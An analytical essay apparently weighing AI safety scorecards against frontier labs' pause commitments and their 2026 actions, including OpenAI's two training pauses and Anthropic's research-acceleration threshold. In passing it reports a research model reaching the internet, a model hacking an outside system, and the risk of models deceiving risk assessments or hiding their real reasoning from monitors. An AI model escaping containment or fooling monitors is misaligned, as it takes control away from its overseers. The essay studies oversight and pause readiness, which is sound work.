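The finding about pause pledges became broader with each summary. In its detailed discussion of safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer as saying that "Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The executive summary attributes the second half of that sentence to "reviewers" and applies it to all four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* then reported that the panel had said this about the changes as a whole. In the full report, a reviewer does say that OpenAI, Google and Meta also retreated, but the remark about damage to everyone's frameworks was about Anthropic.

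That remark also doesn't fit the dates well. OpenAI adopted its current wording in April 2025, and by December 2025 METR was quoting a Google framework that only implied a halt. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, and Meta followed in April. Anthropic's example may have influenced Meta, but it cannot explain what OpenAI and Google had already done.

In the two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute added that the companies had retreated "despite calling publicly for a pause". The full report describes no such call from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. This support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that each could verify. A company can consistently favour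 a joint pause while refusing to promise that it will stop alone, so the word "despite" wrongly implies a contradiction.

The institute's recommendations are narrower than its headline. It asked Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and Google to reverse its "backsliding", but it did not ask OpenAI or Meta to restore a promise to pause. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal safety advisory group, and that Meta adopt measurable thresholds and audits.

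### What changed at Google, Meta and OpenAI

The table gives the wording that the institute showed its reviewers, along with OpenAI's earlier rule on development, which appeared in the 2024 edition.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when safeguards fall behind | February 2026: delay "as needed" while it believes it has a significant lead |
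| OpenAI | 2023: deploy only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower, develop further only if it is "high" or lower | April 2025: halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, with an exception for rivals' conduct |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0: "would put on hold" deployment or development; version 2.0: a response "may involve" doing so | Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no commitment, by the institute's reading |
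| Meta | Version 1.1: "Stop" at the critical threshold, "Do not release" at the high one | April 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

Google's decline is the easiest to follow because each version of its safety framework makes a weaker pause commitment than the last. The original promise was also weaker than the Future of Life Institute implies in its 2026 grading sheet. There, the institute quotes "we would put on hold further deployment or development" from version 1.0 but omits the alternative to a pause that it included in its 2024 sheets.

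"No commitment" is also slightly too strong for the latest versions. Elsewhere in the same sheets, the institute records that Google will deploy a model externally only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google has kept this rule, which could hold back a release, but it has dropped any explicit promise to stop development. That promise matters more for a model that can do AI research inside the company.

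The institute calls the "Stop" commitment the only "hard halt" in Meta's previous framework. That overstates the commitment, because Meta had promised to stop only if it could not mitigate the risk, and the framework had no threshold for automated research.

The replacement is still clearly weaker. Under the new framework, a model can count as critical if its deployment could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Yet Meta's prescribed response is to develop with mitigations. Perhaps Meta means that its staff should keep working on the model and release it in some safer way, or only once they have found a safeguard. But the new label, unlike the old one, doesn't specify what they should do if no safeguard exists.

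Meta promises less about stopping than it did in 2025, but it gives more attention to automated research. Its new framework adds loss of control as a risk, and the planned work in that area includes tracking how autonomous research affects the rate of AI progress.

OpenAI's retreat is the hardest to judge because the institute compared the company's 2023 rule on deployment with its 2025 rule on development. Comparing the development rules from both years shows a smaller retreat. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could continue development only if safeguards had kept the remaining risk at "high" or lower. Under the current one, it must halt development when a model reaches the Critical level and may resume once it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. Specifying a safeguard is easier than showing that the risk has fallen, so OpenAI did loosen its promise, but it also added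 a separate category for self-improvement, which the 2023 framework lacked.

The institute also quotes OpenAI as saying that it "may adjust its requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The short quotation makes this exception look more open-ended than it is, because the grading sheet on existential safety leaves out the conditions that limit it. The grading sheet on frameworks lists them.

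Of the four companies, only OpenAI still promises to halt development when a model reaches a stated AI R&D threshold.

### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels, each meant for more capable models than the last. It originally promised to stop scaling up or delay deployment if it became able to train a model that needed a higher tier before that tier's safeguards were ready. It did not mention competitors in that promise.

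The institute skips from this promise to version 3.0, omitting version 2.2, whose exception for rivals' conduct already made the pledge depend on competitors in practice. Version 3.0 still changed a great deal. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception to avoid a pause. Version 3.0 requires a pause only when Anthropic believes it is well ahead.

In that situation, Anthropic says it will hold back its models for as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The Future of Life Institute omits some words just before this passage, so its readers cannot see what the delay has to achieve. It also describes the new policy as offering only "consideration" of a pause. This understates the policy, because Anthropic does commit to a delay, though the condition limits that commitment.

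An example with invented numbers shows how limited the promise is. Suppose that Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival and doesn't consider a lead of less than three months significant. If Anthropic pauses and the rival continues at its usual pace, the lead shrinks by a month for every month of the pause, so the promise lapses after three months. That is long enough to build a missing safeguard that takes two months, but if the safeguard takes six, Anthropic may resume with the work half finished without breaking its promise.

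Whether the condition applies depends on what Anthropic itself believes, and the quoted sentence gives no measure of "significant". When the institute collected its evidence, it considered Anthropic's Mythos the strongest existing model, so the clause could well have mattered in 2026. But having the best model does not show how long rivals would need to catch up, and outsiders cannot see what rivals have not yet released.

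In other respects, Anthropic now promises more. By the time the reviewers graded the policy, it had reached version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, and its main additions were these:

- Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how it decided whether to continue development and deployment.
- About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.
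- If a risk report covers a model past the AI R&D threshold and Anthropic has removed significant information from it, at least one outside reviewer must examine a nearly complete version.
- Anthropic will keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic's chief executive makes the final decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve it. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. This extra check is sensible because a company under pressure will be tempted to conclude that its rivals are worse.

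Measured by the five parts of pause readiness, version 3.2 improves the outside checks and requires more people to agree before Anthropic can rely on its rivals' conduct. But it weakens the required action, which leaves an outside reviewer with less to check. The annual review covers procedure rather than outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written its reports and consulted the right people even if it had continued training.

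Anthropic also concedes that it expects AI systems to carry out much of the analysis behind its own risk assessments, and that those systems may be good at deception. Any developer whose models do its research faces the same problem. Anthropic's policy includes stricter controls that might help only as recommendations for the whole industry. Examples are restricting what each part of the company can see and enforcing usage rules even against the chief executive.

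### Can stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic says it made the change because the level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and because it could be counterproductive for one developer to adopt strong safeguards regardless of what the others do.

Invented figures can show what this argument depends on. Suppose a careless company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has an independent 2% chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.8%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 10%. Stopping alone therefore helps, but less than one might hope.

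Stopping does harm only if the careful company's presence makes the careless one safer. In this example, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 10% to about 8% just to offset the risk it adds itself. It might do this by publishing safety research that the rival uses, showing customers that safer models sell, or persuading governments to regulate. Anthropic says it hopes to advance the industry-wide recommendations through its example, technical solutions and advocacy, so its argument does rest on this kind of influence. But a rival that sees a strong competitor close behind may instead hurry, in which case stopping would help more than the simple calculation suggests.

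Either effect is hard to measure, but a company that relies on its good example to influence others has to accept that a weaker pledge also sets an example.

The reviewers answered Anthropic with an argument about incentives. They observed that all the developers now treat strict safeguards as unnecessary when competitors lack them, and the institute concluded that this encourages a race to the bottom. Each company treats the danger from the others as fixed, so each can truthfully say that stopping would remove only a small share of the total. The reviewers therefore want the promise to pause to be a "genuine and unilateral red line".

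This is a good account of how everyone could end up with weak pledges, but it leaves open what one company should do once the others have weakened theirs. If rivals would ignore a unilateral pledge, keeping it doesn't stop the race. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop would answer the reviewers' worry more directly, provided each company could check on the others. Anthropic's lead condition is not such a promise, because a rival's offer to stop would not trigger it. The joint pause that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed in June comes closer, but neither company has committed to the terms.

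Two panelists commented on the retreat in their own names. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in remarks published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the policies do. Anthropic's rules would allow a release that carried a high absolute risk if rivals posed a similar one, which is worrying, but they don't show that the company plans such a release. David Krueger of the University of Montreal welcomed the chief executives' gestures towards a coordinated pause but said they were still not telling people how urgent the risk was.

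Axios pointed out that Russell, Krueger and another panelist, Tegan Maharaj, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. It still took the main finding seriously and suggested that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

People outside the panel had disagreed about pause pledges before Anthropic acted. Stein-Perlman had argued against unilateral pauses, while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI had warned that exceptions for rivals' conduct could weaken standards everywhere. They disagreed partly about what a pledge is for, since Stein-Perlman was considering how a careful company should act in a race and SaferAI was considering what a public document should commit a company to.

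New laws make the wording more important. California already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and an Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, provides for annual independent audits of compliance. The reviewers see such laws as an effective way to influence developers. But where a law holds a company to its own framework, an auditor cannot fault the company for breaking a promise it has deleted. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to remove the promises it is least sure of keeping, and a promise to pause while competitors continue is likely to be one of them.

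### Grades that rose as pledges weakened

Only Anthropic and Meta removed pause language between the winter and summer editions. They were also the only two of the four companies whose grades for safety frameworks went up.

The reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and levels of risk, and they liked its named officer and outside reviews. They credited Meta with strong threat modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm. The grading scale also favours detail. In 2024, a B meant that the framework protected society with high confidence. In the 2026 version, the Future of Life Institute described a B as a "robust framework" with defined thresholds and oversight, which a company can have without promising to stop anything.

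Anthropic's rise may also be tiny. Its winter score for frameworks was 2.65, and a B- starts at 2.7, so it needed only 0.05 more to reach that grade. If six reviewers graded the domain, one of them could have made the difference by raising a B- to a B. The panel had also changed slightly, with Robert Trager of Oxford joining it.

xAI provides a rough check on how far grades drift by themselves. Its framework dates from August 2025, so reviewers had the same document in front of them for both editions. Its grade nevertheless fell from a D+ (1.50) to a D, a drop of at least 0.2. A change of that size at Anthropic would therefore be weak evidence that its framework had got better. The more secure point is that its grade did not fall, even though the panel singled out its retreat for criticism.

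Anthropic's rise in existential safety is more surprising, because the institute included the evidence about the four companies' pause wording in that domain's grading sheet. The domain also covers monitoring, published safety research and support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant pieces of research from Anthropic, more than from any other company. It says the three leading companies scored above the rest only because of their research and support for others, and that none of them had an explicit safety strategy. A company can therefore keep or improve its grade by publishing papers while its commitments get weaker.

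Anthropic's overall score barely changed, falling from 2.67 to 2.66, even though the company had just abandoned its best-known promise. Its grades in individual domains changed more. Risk assessment dropped from a B to a C+ and information sharing from an A- to a B+, but gains in the other four domains almost offset these losses.

The arithmetic shows how little a pause pledge could have affected the result. A D+ is worth at least 1.3 and each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so if every reviewer had given Anthropic an F for existential safety, its overall score would have fallen by about

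1.3 ÷ 6 = 0.22

and ended at 2.44. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the grade would have stayed the same. The institute publishes only letters for the summer domain scores, and Anthropic's could have been as high as 1.69. In that case the overall score would have fallen by 0.28 to 2.38, which is still a C+.

If the reviewers had considered only the broken pledge and given Anthropic an F for safety frameworks, its score would have dropped to between 1.88 and 1.99, a C-. It would have ranked third, just behind Google DeepMind and more than half a point ahead of Meta.

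A developer's letter grade can also change because of a small shift in its score that is unrelated to pausing. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its overall score fell by 0.03, from just above the boundary to just below it. Its framework had not changed since April 2025.

The overall grade is therefore nearly useless for judging whether a company will pause, and the framework grade is not much better. Anthropic has a higher framework grade than OpenAI even though its promise is weaker. Anthropic may resume once it has lost its lead, whereas OpenAI still promises to halt when a model can fully automate its research.

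## How the ratings compare with what companies did in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. All four trackers had published their latest editions by July, so these events are a fair test of the ratings, but three events are too few to validate or refute a rating system. If a scorecard with no predictive value had an even chance of being right about each event, it would be right about all three one time in eight. The two pauses are also hardly separate tests, since they happened within two months at the same company and both followed a failure to contain a model. The events can still show which of the trackers' findings would have helped someone foresee what happened.

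### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

Anthropic disclosed the news in the prospectus for its stock market listing, successive versions of which Zinner (2026) compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration in its research only afterwards. In an amended version a week later, it said that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

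Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's policy has two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of improvement. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" this doubling, but AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and a continuing trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

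Counting expectations avoids a weakness in OpenAI's lagging indicator, under which a halt begins only after several months of very fast progress. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

The policy did not require a pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of what it intends to achieve. Besides logging critical AI development work, the company plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, according to Zinner. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes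 combined. The policy makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic can also revise the goals it has promised to pursue. In one update to the roadmap, it wrote that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase of that work. Admitting that a goal looks unrealistic is better than quietly missing it, but a promise to pursue goals is much weaker if the company can change them.

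Anthropic's promise to hold back while it believes it has a significant lead was the only provision that might have forced a delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, but outsiders could not tell whether any of them applied in November.

At first Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a short waiting period for new models and a delay to the next one, neither of which the threshold required.

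The scorecards would have given readers different expectations. METR's comparison and SaferAI's detailed scoring both cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still provided for a pause, so someone relying on either would have expected more from Anthropic than a list of goals. The Future of Life Institute would have encouraged the same mistake by giving Anthropic a B-, the best framework grade of any company, although its written findings correctly warned that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pledge. Stein-Perlman, who had given Anthropic his highest score, came closest to predicting what companies did when he said he did not expect test results to affect their decisions much.

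### METR's estimate of the pace

METR had been examining the same question from inside Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November, between the two amendments to the prospectus. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free in the analysis.

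Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, but it could turn down individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score:

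| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Earlier progress packed into 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate much more, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the pace as around twice that of a year ago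 but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

These estimates don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public findings that it had. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. According to Zinner, however, the policy compares the current pace both with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI and with what it would expect now without that help. If METR's central guesses are right, the second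 comparison is harder to pass. At twice the old pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The ratio is then

2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67,

which is short of a doubling. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it. That is within METR's range but near the top. If the doubling must hold on both comparisons, Anthropic had good reason to rely on what it expected instead of what it had measured.

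Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra explains why it could be compatible with only a doubling of progress. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times the labour.

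The measure a company chooses therefore greatly affects when its pause commitment takes effect. A company that promised to stop when AI made its researchers five times as productive might have to stop long before its overall progress doubled. Anthropic chose overall progress, which is more directly related to the danger but takes longer to show a change.

### What public documents could not show

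Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the main public evidence about the threshold before METR's assessment. In it, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold.

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one indicator in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, or nearly two years' progress in one. It said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

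The disagreement was more about disclosure than about danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Still, a reader of the public report would have thought the models were further below the threshold than Anthropic's own staff believed.

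The table compares what outsiders could learn from public documents with what METR learned inside the company.

| Question | From public documents | From inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic close to its threshold in August? | The acceleration was below 2 | The central estimate was just below 2, and more than 2 was plausible |
| Did the pace change for good? | Released models could also fit a single jump, followed by the old pace | Newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible |
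| When did a model start helping with research? | At the latest, when Anthropic released it | When most employees got access to it |
| How fast will progress become? | Anthropic expects to meet the threshold | Forecasts for a future model, which Anthropic redacted |

The second row comes partly from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which puts the earlier public estimate of the acceleration at about 1.7 times and the estimate with recent internal models at about 1.9 times. The change is modest, but it makes the idea of a single jump harder to defend. Trackers could not have found any of this by reading frameworks.

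METR's access had limits too, and the public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. His argument is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI research could bring about what the threshold is meant to guard against. But it justifies withholding methods better than it justifies withholding a summary figure such as 1.97, which METR was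 eventually able to publish.

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The staff survey behind the claim was small and coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It also warned that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Six months later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold through such acceleration.

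The Future of Life Institute's summer panel had also marked Anthropic down for risk assessment, in line with METR's criticism, but readers cannot tell from a letter grade what was wrong with the evidence.

The terms of access varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change. A company with a veto could in principle publish only the favourable reviews, so readers need to know the terms as well as the findings. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) describes a broader arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to that of employees. It also says that evaluators should not hold shares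 in the company or depend on it.

### OpenAI's pause in August

Anthropic met the threshold in its policy, but the policy did not lead to a pause. OpenAI paused, though there was no sign that it had met its own threshold for a halt over self-improvement.

OpenAI had already restricted one model earlier in the summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model for long-running tasks that the company was trying out internally. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access to it and used the failures to design new tests.

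The larger pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on US Rep. Lieu's website, said on 10 August that OpenAI had halted some "internal activities" with a new model. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating for cybersecurity.

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work:

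- Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.
- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.
- It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, and that run had not started when OpenAI announced the pause.

In this account, OpenAI did not say who made the decision, only that "we" had slowed the pace of scaling. Under its framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company did not say whether it had used that procedure.

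OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably did not require the whole pause. It requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might be one. That would justify stopping work on Astra, but OpenAI also paused training on other models. The company described the pause as a choice to take the time it needed, and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

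OpenAI resumed work in stages. It isolated its research jobs from the internet and from each other, tested the defences with simulated attacks, and extended its monitoring. Jobs could restart once they met the new security standard, and safety research had priority. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments, but it did not say how much would be enough.

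OpenAI also adopted a rule that resembles a small pause commitment. Its monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the safety, security and research teams "are expected to pause the activity". The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

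The rule works only if the monitors notice the problem. They rely partly on a model's written reasoning, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this reasoning does not always accurately describe what the model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

### The September pause, and a score for both

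OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This looks like the kind of breach the August rule was meant to catch, but that rule required staff to pause the activity in question, and OpenAI stopped much more. It is unclear who gave the order and whether any written rule required such a broad halt.

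The changes OpenAI has made since then suggest which safeguards it wanted. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff may take up to half an hour to decide whether an alert is real, so most of any future delay will come from that decision.

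The table shows how both pauses score on the five parts of pause readiness. "Partly" means OpenAI did something specific but had not published a rule that clearly required it.

| Part | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly: a break-in and preliminary test results | Partly: a model reached the internet, which the August rule may have covered |
| Required action | Partly: a clear stop to some training, but OpenAI chose its extent | Partly: a broader stop, apparently also of OpenAI's choosing |
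| Authority | No: OpenAI named no decision-maker | Unclear |
| Outside check | No: the public relied on OpenAI's account | None known |
| Condition for resuming | Partly: a security standard for each job, but no stated standard for alignment | Partly: new containment measures, but no published test for restarting |

With half a mark for each "partly", each pause scores 1.5 out of 5, which is low for a real stop that required sacrifice. OpenAI showed that it can halt its most important work. In August it gave its own safety as the reason and made no exception for what rivals were doing. But because it had not committed to pausing in advance, nobody can infer that it would do the same next time, when a product launch might be closer or the evidence less embarrassing.

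The ratings were only a partial guide to the August pause. METR had recorded that OpenAI would halt development under some conditions, and SaferAI gave the company 50% for its policy on halting, the joint highest mark. Both fit the pause reasonably well. But AI Lab Watch had given OpenAI 2% for preventing scheming and nothing for planning, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described it as racing towards self-improvement. Someone who had read only those two assessments would have been surprised by the pause. None of the trackers separately measured whether a company would stop after an accident, which mattered most in both pauses.

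The companies' actions in 2026 don't show that OpenAI is more willing to stop than Anthropic, which the trackers ranked higher. Systems from Anthropic and Meta had also been involved in security incidents by August, according to the report on Lieu's website. Meta said one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up its access wrongly. But the incidents may have differed greatly in seriousness, and a company has more reason to pause after a worse one.

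Neither pause tested OpenAI's promise about self-improvement. If OpenAI were improving its models at the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, it would still be far below the fivefold pace in its own lagging indicator. It may be some time before OpenAI reaches the threshold at which it promised to halt. Anthropic set a much lower threshold but did not promise to halt on reaching it.

### Promises that no scorecard has graded

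In the autumn, company leaders began making new promises about the pace of AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and on 30 November he set out five principles that he wants written into law, summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, and it is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, between November and January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

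Anthropic has committed not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after it finishes training. The commitment is unilateral, which makes it notable after Anthropic's retreat in February. A METR team with access like an employee's could probably check whether Anthropic complies. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and decides which models count as an advance. The wait also ends after two weeks whatever the staff have found, so it limits the speed of development more than it commits Anthropic to a pause.

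Anthropic's offer to slow down is mild. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it inadequate and considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to extremely powerful AI. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 12 weeks. The effective delay may be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using the previous model for its research during each wait. The six-week delay to pretraining could slow the company more than the waits for the next three models combined, but it happens only once.

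On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is closer to a framework with thresholds, but it does not yet require OpenAI to do anything because it depends on agreement among competitors.

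The commitment with the nearest deadline concerns outside auditors. In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Anyone will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the auditors' access and freedom to publish will matter more. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

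## How reliable the scorecards are

The events of 2026 tested the ratings of only two companies. Readers can also compare the ratings with each other and check the evidence and arithmetic behind them. The ratings do well on the simplest check, comparison with each other, because SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute all put Anthropic first. If three graders ranked the same five companies at random, all three would put the same company first only one time in 25.

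The scorecards agree less about the lower-ranked companies. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google 21%.

### How closely the rankings match

The trackers use different scales, so their rankings are easier to compare than their scores. Five companies appear both in SaferAI's paper and in the winter 2025 AI Safety Index:

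| Company | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Index score | Index rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.31 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 1.10 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.08 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 1.17 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A rank correlation turns these differences into one number. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 6, so for five companies the correlation is

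1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7.

The agreement with SaferAI's ranking looks fairly good, but it is weak evidence because it covers only five companies. Of the 120 possible ways to rank them, 14 would match SaferAI's ranking at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about 12% of the time.

The correlation is also sensitive to small differences in score. Meta was only 0.07 points behind xAI in the index and one percentage point ahead of Google in SaferAI's paper. If either pair changed places, the correlation would be 0.9, and if both did, the rankings would be identical. Meta did overtake xAI in the summer 2026 index, which raised the correlation to 0.9. The closer match is partly luck, because by then Meta had replaced the framework that SaferAI's researchers graded.

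AI Lab Watch's ranking of the same five companies correlates at 0.7 with SaferAI's and at 0.8 with the winter index, but these figures have the same weakness.

### Why Google and Meta change places

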